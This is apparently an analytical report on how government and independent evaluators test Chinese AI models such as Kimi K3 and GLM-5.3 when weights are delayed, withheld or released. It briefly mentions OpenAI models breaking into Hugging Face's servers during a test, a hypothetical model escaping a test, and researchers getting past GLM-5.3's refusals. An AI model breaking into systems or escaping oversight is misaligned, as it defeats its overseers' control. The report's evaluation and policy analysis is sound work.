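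Claude's answers don't reveal the structure of its network, so Moonshot could not have copied the arrangement of K3's layers from them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* found that K3 has the same pattern of layers as Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with one fifty-eighth as many parameters. This is good evidence that Moonshot developed its own design and learned to train it at a very large scale. The weights can't show how much of K3's skill at coding or office work came from Moonshot's own efforts.

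American models are not a fully independent standard of comparison either. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training. The Trump administration defends some distillation as legitimate but objects to covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That distinction matters for policy, but a model can gain the same skills from another model's answers with or without permission.

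## What evaluators could measure when weights were late or withheld

Chinese developers sometimes sell access to a new model for days or weeks before they publish its weights, and they keep the weights of some models private. Without the weights, outsiders can test a model only through the developer's service or with the developer's help. Comparing those tests with tests of downloaded copies helps show which findings require the weights. The comparison is rough because the models differ and evaluators test them for different purposes.

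### Kimi K3 before the weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. UK AISI planned to wait for the weights and then test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using both short tasks and simulated networks.

UK AISI and CAISI had already published a joint preliminary assessment on July 23, a week after the launch. They said they had run only a "selective set" of cyber tests because of K3's hosting setup, which they did not describe. CAISI usually downloads a model's weights, and UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro without using their developers' services. Neither approach would have worked for K3 then unless Moonshot had shared the weights privately, so the agencies may well have tested K3 on servers Moonshot controlled.

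K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome in the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's true rate of achieving it on similar tasks is therefore probably below about 7 percent.

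On "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The two most reliable American models completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs.

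In UK AISI's earlier tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on a 32-step network. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so K3 was roughly five months behind on this measure, though the agencies did not express its lag in months.

UK AISI and CAISI also gave K3 an overall cyber score, using a method inspired by Item Response Theory. They based K3's score on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity, so K3's margin of error was wider. That margin doesn't cover the possibility that exploit writing is a poor guide to other cyber skills. Mythos Preview, for example, led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but not on CAISI's security puzzles. K3 did somewhat better relative to the American models on the simulated network than on ExploitBench, but the network result did not count toward its score.

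The assessment of K3's safeguards is also hard to interpret. The safeguards didn't stop K3 from attempting the exploits and the network attack, but readers don't know whether the hosting setup included Moonshot's filters. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 didn't have this problem, because CAISI ran the weights without filters.

The table compares the scope of the K3 assessment with that of three others.

| Model | Weights at the time | What the government assessment covered |
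|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Public | Capability in several fields, and censorship in four languages |
| GLM-5.2 | Public | Overall capability, cyber, sensitive biology questions, jailbreaks and hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | Promised within days | Exploit writing and an attack on a simulated network |
| GLM-5.3 | Public | Cyber |

K3's assessment was probably narrow partly because the weights were missing, since the agencies themselves attributed the narrow scope to the hosting. Assessments can also be narrow for other reasons. CAISI had GLM-5.3's weights and still published only a cyber assessment, presumably because that model's cyber skills were what worried people.

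### Kimi K3 after the weights

Moonshot released K3's weights with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The agencies could then have run K3 on their own machines.

The two agencies updated their joint assessment on August 12, about two weeks after the weights were due, without explaining what they had changed. In the updated version, they still call the results preliminary and base K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. Neither agency appears to have published a fuller test since, so the official estimate has not visibly changed.

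UK AISI may have run its planned tests and withheld the results, as it did for a time with its 2025 tests of open-weight models. K3 is also expensive to host. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Less than three weeks after K3's weights were due, Z.ai also announced GLM-5.3, which soon became the more urgent model to test.

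The closest thing to a follow-up came from Z.ai, a competitor. In the cyber results it published with GLM-5.3 in August, K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Z.ai ran these tests itself, its result supports the agencies' early score for K3. But the figures are so close to the agencies' own that Z.ai may have reused them.

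Outside researchers used the weights to study other questions. One group worked out from K3's configuration file how its layers handle long texts, and Agarwal compared Moonshot's own service with a copy running without filters. Neither study was possible in the first days after the launch.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would withhold the weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, Axios reported. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) includes a comment from a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, that this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

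Reports differ on who else could use the model during the delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and ordinary API prices. eWeek reported that Z.ai sold general access but kept sensitive exploit features for its partners, so both accounts could be right. If so, a paying customer could have measured how well GLM-5.3 writes code, but perhaps not the cyber skills that had caused the delay.

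Outsiders learned a good deal about GLM-5.3's general ability. It scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations and is produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That was level with Kimi K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 61. GLM-5.3 also ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test built from difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Outsiders also had a good idea of how the model was made, because Z.ai built it by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public.

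Evaluators knew much less about its cyber skills. The published scores came from Z.ai, and the general index was little help because K3 and GLM-5.3 tied on it but scored 32 and 54 percent, respectively, on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests.

Evaluators could check one of Z.ai's claims without the weights. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. That software's maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. But the total covers several GLM models, and evaluators can't tell from it how much human help the models had.

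People argued about the danger of GLM-5.3 before anyone outside Z.ai had published a cyber test of it. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open-weight models with such cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Brockman was relying on Z.ai's own description. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might be exaggerated, citing K3's failure to achieve code execution on any ExploitBench task.

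K3's results were a poor guide to GLM-5.3's. On the same benchmark, run by Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight of the 41 tasks, 日本時事新聞 reported. The two tests used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since CAISI and Z.ai also measured much higher scores for GLM-5.3 than the agencies had found for K3.

CAISI published the first independent government results on September 17, almost five weeks after the announcement and about three weeks after the weights were due. CAISI and the later testers broadly confirmed Z.ai's claims about exploit writing. The delay therefore left outsiders uncertain about GLM-5.3's cyber ability for about a month but did not mislead them.

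Later testing gave less support to Z.ai's claims about safeguards. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later used simple techniques to get past the model's refusals most of the time, and described GLM-5.3 as lacking "meaningful safeguards to limit misuse." Someone testing Z.ai's service in August would have encountered all three protections and might have formed a better impression of them.

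### Alibaba's and ByteDance's closed models

K3 and GLM-5.3 were closed only briefly, but Alibaba and ByteDance have kept some of their leading models on their own servers, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. However, three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release its weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Alibaba said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and claimed that only Claude Fable 5 was better. While the model was available only as a preview, outsiders could test the claim about its performance but could not verify its size.

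Western researchers have studied several of these closed models. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power was used to train Doubao-pro. Ablove and colleagues tested the filters on Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 Max. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* covered Qwen3 Max's answers about Taiwan. The last two studies are about censorship, which an outsider can study with a list of questions and an ordinary account.

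CAISI's published assessments of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models all dealt with models whose weights were public or promised, and none covered Alibaba's Max or ByteDance's Doubao models. CAISI's tests of jailbreaks, hijacking and agreement with party talking points therefore provide no direct evidence about those two companies' closed models. UK AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag provides none either, because it compared open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones. UK AISI chose the Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

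Censorship is also harder to trace in a closed model. When Ablove and colleagues asked about Tiananmen Square, filters at both DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the question before the model could answer. Anyone can run the weights of DeepSeek's V3 without the filter to see what it would have said, but only ByteDance can do the same for Doubao.

The researchers could read one of Qwen-2.5 Max's blocked answers only because Alibaba's filter acted after the server had sent the answer. Alibaba could prevent this by checking answers before sending them.

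Adoption is also harder to measure. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since one company may serve thousands of users from a single copy. But for a model available only through an API, the developer holds most of the usage figures and can choose which to publish.

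### What an API test can't settle

Evaluators reveal part of a private test to the developer whenever they run it through the developer's API. With a set of short questions, the developer sees the questions but not necessarily the correct answers. A test of an AI agent can reveal more, because although the simulated network may run on the evaluator's machines, the model needs the result of each command before it can choose the next one. If K3 ran on Moonshot's servers, Moonshot could have recorded all ten attacks on "The Last Ones", including the successful run, which would amount to a complete solution.

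An evaluator could avoid this by using only public tests, but that increases the risk that the model has seen the tasks before. As a compromise, it could prepare some private tests for a single use. That is affordable for short questions but much less so for a network that experts had to build.

Testers also have trouble telling which model they are testing. In August, users of OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many models, tried an anonymous model called Ox Alpha. They could judge the quality of its answers but did not know who had made it. Z.ai later confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, and released its weights.

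A swap of one model for another under the same name can be just as hard to notice. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training. Moonshot gave it a new name, but a company could make a smaller update of the same kind and keep the old name. Testers who send the same prompts every week might notice the change, but without the weights they could not retest the old version.

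Filters interfere less with API tests if the developer cooperates. CAISI tested the American models through cloud APIs too, but their filters were off, so it could measure their full ability. An API test of a Chinese model could be equally informative if the developer agreed to the same terms, but a US government agency might find it hard to get those terms from ByteDance or to verify that ByteDance had turned off every filter.

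The developer also decides who gets an account. UK AISI lists monitoring, banning users and withdrawing a model among the protections that developers give up when they release weights. Each can also interfere with an evaluation. An evaluator's account that sends hundreds of requests for exploits looks much like an attacker's, so the developer may block it halfway through a test. The evaluator can ask for permission first, but then the developer knows which account is the evaluator's and can treat it differently.

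A service can also vary by country. China's registration rule covers services offered to the public in China, so a company may filter its Chinese app more strictly than an API it sells abroad. A tester in London who used only the foreign API could miss censorship that users in Beijing encounter. Some services may not accept foreign customers.

An ordinary API also gives no access to the model's internals. Evaluators can still look for censorship or hidden behavior by varying their prompts, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen Hamilton did, but they can't alter the model's activations to find out what causes the behavior.

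### What API tests do well

Much of the public ranking of AI models doesn't need weights. Artificial Analysis scored Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro before their weights were released. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights for November 4. By October 24, Franzen had reported that it had overtaken the leading open-weight models, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis's index. The weights are now available on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

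Testing through an API is also cheap. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai charges $1.40 per million new input tokens, $0.26 per million input tokens it has recently processed and stored, and $4.40 per million output tokens. In a long agent test, most of the input is earlier text that the model rereads at each step. A run with 97 million stored input tokens, 2 million new ones and 1 million output tokens would cost about $32. To run the same test privately, an evaluator would need at least ten 80-gigabyte chips just to hold an 8-bit copy of the model's 753 billion parameters.

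Speed matters most before a release, when bad results could still persuade a developer to wait. The joint assessment of K3 came out four days before the weights were due, so it could have affected the decision to release them. There is no public sign that it did, and its finding that K3 was well below the frontier gave Moonshot little reason to delay. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was much broader, but it is dated July 8, about three weeks after the model became available to download and too late to affect its release.

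An API test can also reveal problems that tests of the weights miss. Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek model passed the company's own censorship check, but a test of its API could have shown that customers were getting a compressed version that still refused some topics.

Filters can make a capable model useless for a particular job. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped leading American models from helping, according to Axios. CAISI's capability tests, run with the filters off, correctly ranked several models from those American developers above GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. But a test of the ordinary service, with its filters on, would have been more useful to Hugging Face's investigators.

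Once the weights are public, most users may no longer reach the model through the developer's API. An analyst interviewed for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer Moonshot's K3 after its release, which would let the model run on computing power that Moonshot lacked. A test of Moonshot's API would then cover only the service its own customers get, and evaluators would need to test other hosts separately.

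## What could no longer be seen if releases stopped

Downloaded weights show what a developer has published, not the best model it has or the best in the country, so evaluators already can't see some of Chinese AI. How much more they would be unable to see if releases stopped depends on what developers offered instead.

### Released models and the best models

A company can use a model for months in its own research, or to produce training data, without offering it to anyone. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed both published and unreleased models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Other models are sold without their weights. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters.

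One incident showed how little outsiders know about American companies' unreleased models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers from a private research environment, before any outside audit would have taken place. The public learned of it from the two companies' blog posts. If an unreleased Chinese model did something similar, tests of its developer's older, released models might have given no warning.

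State and military systems are harder still to observe. Remler cites research by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau on the use of DeepSeek's models by China's military and police. When an army builds on a public model, foreign evaluators can at least study the same model and train it further on similar material, though they can't reproduce the army's secret data or the tools it connects to the model.

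China's draft export rules of October 2026 would ban the export of two kinds of system that analysts would most like to see. According to 荣, these are large models trained on the country's "core data" and high-performing agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft doesn't prove that China has such systems, but any that exist are unlikely to be available for download abroad.

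Tests of general-purpose models can also miss abilities that come from using AI in industry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, argues that Chinese factories and robots generate specialized data that American companies can't easily match. A model trained on a manufacturer's private data might be the best in the world at its task and never appear on a public ranking.

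The best published Chinese model is a lower bound on what China can do. For chatbots and coding tools, the bound may be close to China's actual capability, since companies that compete for customers have a reason to sell their best work. Analysts can infer much less from it about what the military can do.

### Release dates and completion dates

Evaluators report lags measured from one model's release to another's. Some developers wait longer than others to release a finished model.

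Suppose an American company finishes a model on January 1 and holds it for three months, releasing it on April 1. A Chinese company releases an equally capable model on October 1, having finished it on September 1. The releases are six months apart, but the completion dates are eight months apart. In general,

completion lag = release lag + American delay − Chinese delay,

which here is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months. If the Chinese company had held its model for five months, the completion lag would have been only four.

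Outsiders rarely know either delay. If an analyst knew only that the American company had waited between one and six months before release and the Chinese company at most two, the same six-month release lag could mean a completion lag of 5 to 12 months. That range is wider than most of the disagreements between CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI.

The formula also shows how an analyst who knew only the release dates might conclude that China was falling behind when its companies had only changed their publishing habits. Suppose the completion lag stays at eight months, but Chinese companies begin to hold their models for five months before releasing them, instead of one. The release lag rises from six months to 8 − 3 + 5 = 10. If they stop releasing altogether, the measured lag grows by a month every month, however fast their researchers are progressing.

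Even the dates depend partly on definitions. K3 was a finished product, but the research on it continued when Moonshot trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and never made it generally available. GLM-5.3 trailed that limited release by four months, but its lag behind a general release can't be measured because there wasn't one.

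### Four degrees of closure

Developers could close their models partly or completely. The table shows what would happen in four cases to each kind of finding that evaluators outside China make about a developer's best model. In the third case, the developer also keeps the weights private.

| Finding | Weights weeks late | Small models open, flagship behind an API | API closed to foreigners | No public product |
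|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ranking | Survives | Survives | Weakens | Ends |
| Private-benchmark testing | Survives, late | Weakens | Ends | Ends |
| Safeguard tests | Survives, late | Weakens | Ends | Ends |
| Censorship tests | Survives | Weakens | Weakens | Ends |
| Internal study | Survives, late | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Compute estimates | Survives, late | Weakens | Weakens | Ends |

Delaying a release by a few weeks destroys no evidence, but it means nobody can check an alarming claim while people are arguing about it, as happened with GLM-5.3's cyber skills. It also lets evaluators with access to the service report problems while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

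If a developer released weights only for its small models, outsiders could rank the flagship through its API, but they would have to reveal their private questions to do so. They could examine the internals of only the smaller models. Those models are useful for developing methods, because models from one company often share training data and political rules, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the flagship itself. Among the DeepSeek-trained Qwen models that Cyberey and Evans tested, the largest refused politically sensitive questions far more often than the smallest, so a researcher with only the smallest would have found the censorship but badly underestimated its extent in the largest.

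Compute estimates would depend on what the developer disclosed. Luong lists Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max at 1 trillion parameters, 36 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^25 operations. By the standard formula, those figures imply about 69 billion active parameters. Only Alibaba can check that number, and if the true number were twice as high, the compute would also be twice as high.

If the API were closed to foreigners, Western institutes could no longer test the models directly. They would still have scores published in China and answers that Chinese users posted online. Those answers can show that a chatbot censors a topic, but not how often, because people post the ones they find striking.

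A government can abruptly close an AI service to foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Potkin reports. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. An evaluator testing either model through the API would have had to stop, but could have continued with downloaded weights.

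A foreign institute might try to reach a closed Chinese service through someone inside the country, but that person could be taking a serious risk. One of Potkin's sources said officials had discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offense. It isn't clear whether lending out an account would count.

With no public product at all, evaluators would have only indirect evidence, such as research papers, chip purchases and traces of attacks. Analysts could still estimate China's total computing power, but not how much of it went into any one model. Traces of attacks are also harder to interpret without the model. After the break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, reports named a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Defenders can download DeepSeek's published models and see what such a tool could do next. If the attacker had used a private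 model, defenders would have had only the traces.

If releases stopped, researchers could still use the weights already downloaded to study censorship or to develop ways of finding backdoors, but those models would soon be a poor guide to current ability. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks a year-old frontier model can handle are only about one sixth as long as those the newest can.

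Closure would weaken only one of the two reasons for testing Chinese models, which is to vet them for use at home. American and British companies couldn't install new models without the weights, so their governments would have fewer to vet. They would still have to deal with the old ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party note that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. If flagships remained available through APIs, some companies would use those, and governments would worry more about the data that customers sent to China. In all four cases, governments would have just as much need to estimate what a rival country can do, but less evidence to go on.

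### Substitutes for weights

API tests have delivered the most so far. They have produced general rankings within days of a launch, several studies of censorship, and a preliminary cyber assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, but no government assessment of a Chinese model as broad as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

**Companies' own reports** have been fairly reliable on capability. For example, Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 held up in later tests. But Z.ai published the score knowing that outsiders would soon have the weights and could expose an inflated result. A company that expects no such check has less reason to be careful, so reports on closed models may be less reliable. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, so their reports contain little about safeguards that outsiders could check.

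Chinese evaluators can run some tests that a foreign API customer can't. Concordia AI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails, and could presumably do the same for a model with private weights if the developer agreed. But DeepSeek paid for that assessment, and a developer that expected bad results could choose not to commission one. The assessment's published risk areas also left out political censorship, which a Chinese organization may not be free to investigate.

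**Research papers** have supplied much of what outsiders know about how Chinese models are made, including DeepSeek's token counts and chip hours. Luong writes that China's leading labs, with some exceptions, have published the details of their models, while American labs treat theirs as trade secrets. A Chinese company that closed its weights to protect a commercial lead would have the same reason to stop describing its methods. Papers are also less useful without the model. The figures in DeepSeek's V3 report are more credible because anyone can confirm the parameter count used in the calculation.

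**Intelligence collection** is the only substitute that could cover unreleased and military systems. The House committees received classified briefings for their November 2026 report and gave it a classified annex, so the US government knows or suspects more than it has published. The public has mostly seen conclusions, such as Michael Kratsios's accusations against Moonshot, which came without evidence that outsiders could test.

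Secret evidence is also hard to correct. When the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 produced an implausibly low score, its staff noticed the error partly because Z.ai and CAISI had published much higher ones. An intelligence agency that made a similar mistake about a secret model would have fewer results to compare with its own. But a stolen document or a source inside a lab could reveal what no test of a published model can, such as a planned military use.

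The US–China dialogue is the newest substitute. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a communications channel for incidents involving advanced AI. A month later, Chan (2026) wrote in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the two governments were still making progress on the channel. The channel is meant for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

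Neither the dialogue nor the channel appears to have produced any public information about what a Chinese model can do, and an incident channel isn't designed to. Washington might learn through it that a Chinese model had escaped from a test, which it could never learn from weights, but only after the event and only if Beijing chose to report it. A dialogue could in principle lead to shared test results, but the other side could decide whether to believe them much more easily if it could run the model itself.

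### What is known about Chinese restrictions

The House committees wrote in their November report that Beijing "has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models." The claim matches Potkin's July 7, 2026, Reuters story, which relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

According to these sources, the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with technology companies over the previous month. Two of them said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The scope was still undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models or never take effect. The ministry and the companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

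Potkin also describes a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May, summarized in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The participants proposed three tiers of rules. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only within China. There is no public evidence that the government has adopted the experts' proposal.

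At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, however, President Xi Jinping pledged Beijing's commitment to open-source models and to AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). Beijing could keep that pledge and still limit a few of the strongest models.

The government published actual draft rules on October 16. They would add 23 AI technologies to a catalog of items whose export China bans or restricts. According to 荣, a large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

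- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute condition would catch few known Chinese models. V4 Pro's pre-training compute is estimated at about a tenth of the threshold, and a rough estimate for Kimi K3 is about a fifth. The parameter limit matters more, because Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed it. V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, which would be enough to restrict it. The ranking condition depends on who ranks the models and which tests they use.

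Two provisions protect open releases. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by China's state television news service, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. V4 Pro's weights are therefore exempt whatever the model's ranking. A company would need a license to publish a new restricted model, but the ministry would grant it automatically and almost immediately.

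The controls would also not cover access through APIs, websites or apps, even for restricted models. They would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, with an easier procedure if the Chinese company used its own overseas cloud. If the ministry applies the draft as its spokesperson described it, evaluators would still have access to both the weights and the APIs they use.

The draft would still give the state a role in releases that companies could previously decide on alone. An automatic license requires an application, so officials would know about a release in advance. The ministry also says it will adjust the catalog as technology develops.

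The provisions on cyber skills are the least clear. The spokesperson listed technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI among the proposed bans, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the proposed restrictions. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model that finds flaws and writes exploits, and the spokesperson did not explain whether publishing such a model would count as exporting either technology. The answer matters to evaluators because they have studied cyber skills more closely than any other ability.

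Until the final catalog takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and judge for themselves whether the rule applies. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, on October 22, a social media account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the registration rule was in force. The public consultation closed on November 15, and the government does not appear to have published a final catalog by early December.

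Companies can restrict access without an order from Beijing. The House committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements. These terms affect how businesses may use the weights, but evaluators can still download and test them.

Western governments could also limit what evaluators can see. Chatham House mentioned in July that the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. A ban only on commercial use would leave the weights available, but one that also covered research would stop much of the independent work on censorship and hidden behavior unless it exempted that work.

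### How much the visibility is worth

According to People's Daily, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, describes Chinese open models as important research samples for institutions overseas. Yang has an obvious interest in promoting Moonshot's products this way, but events in 2026 support the claim. Several independent teams tested GLM-5.3's cyber skills and could compare their results, and nothing comparable has happened with a closed Chinese model.

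Chatham House argues that governments should pay less attention to who is winning the AI race and more to what the models can do, and that Britain's most useful contribution is its ability to test them. It doesn't discuss released weights as a source of that ability, but UK AISI's fullest published tests of Chinese models covered GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, whose weights anyone could download.

Remler also wants governments to measure Chinese systems' capabilities in absolute terms. Remler argues that a focus on relative rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when ..." A model that can run a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous whether or not an American model is better at it. On this view, the least useful finding from the releases is the most widely quoted one, the estimate of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones.

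This is an objection to how people use the results, and it makes access to weights more valuable. To find out whether a model can complete a particular attack, an evaluator needs to run long, private tests with the model's refusals removed. Those tests would be the first to end if developers stopped releasing weights, though evaluators could still rank models roughly for much longer.

Remler proposes a classified program of adversarial testing, run through the Department of Energy, and monthly meetings where allies would share information on Chinese AI. The testing program would complement the releases more than replace them, because testers need a model to attack. They could test a military system only if they obtained it secretly.

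Governments have been slow to use the releases, which skeptics can cite as a reason to doubt their value. Remler counted only three published US assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late, and recommends publishing one within 72 hours of each release. CAISI has since published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the one on K3 jointly with UK AISI. The fastest of these took a week. Governments get less from the weights when they read the results a month late, but that delay is their own fault rather than a flaw in the evidence.

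A doubt that is harder to answer is that China could choose which models to release. If Beijing kept its best cyber models for the military and let companies publish weaker ones, Western analysts might mistake the weaker ones for the limit of Chinese ability. There is no public evidence of such a policy, and companies that need customers would resist it. But even the most thorough tests of published weights could not rule it out. Only intelligence gathering could, so the releases are least suited to military estimates.

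The House committees raise a different objection, that publishing the weights at all is dangerous. They write that anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese legal experts who wanted to keep the most sensitive models from public release reached a similar conclusion. Greg Brockman's warning about GLM-5.3 in August rested on the same concern.

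How the risk of misuse compares with the value to evaluators depends on the model. The weights of a model well behind the frontier give attackers little they don't already have, and evaluators can study its censorship or internals almost as usefully as those of a stronger model. A model with new abilities is both more dangerous to release and more valuable to examine. Governments most want to examine the models that would do the most harm if everyone had them. Nobody has measured the risk or the value well. The harm done with GLM-5.3 is hard to trace, and there is no public example of a Western test that changed a Chinese developer's decision to publish a model's weights.

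The conflict would be smaller if a developer could give the weights only to trusted evaluators. Z.ai took a step in this direction by giving security partners early access to GLM-5.3. To share weights with UK AISI or CAISI, a developer would have to trust a foreign government with its most valuable property, and CAISI's duties include promoting American dominance. China's draft rules could also make such sharing harder. A company that lent an unpublished restricted model to a British institute, to run on the institute's own machines, would apparently need an ordinary export license unless officials accepted the test as joint research. Publishing the same weights would require only an automatic license.
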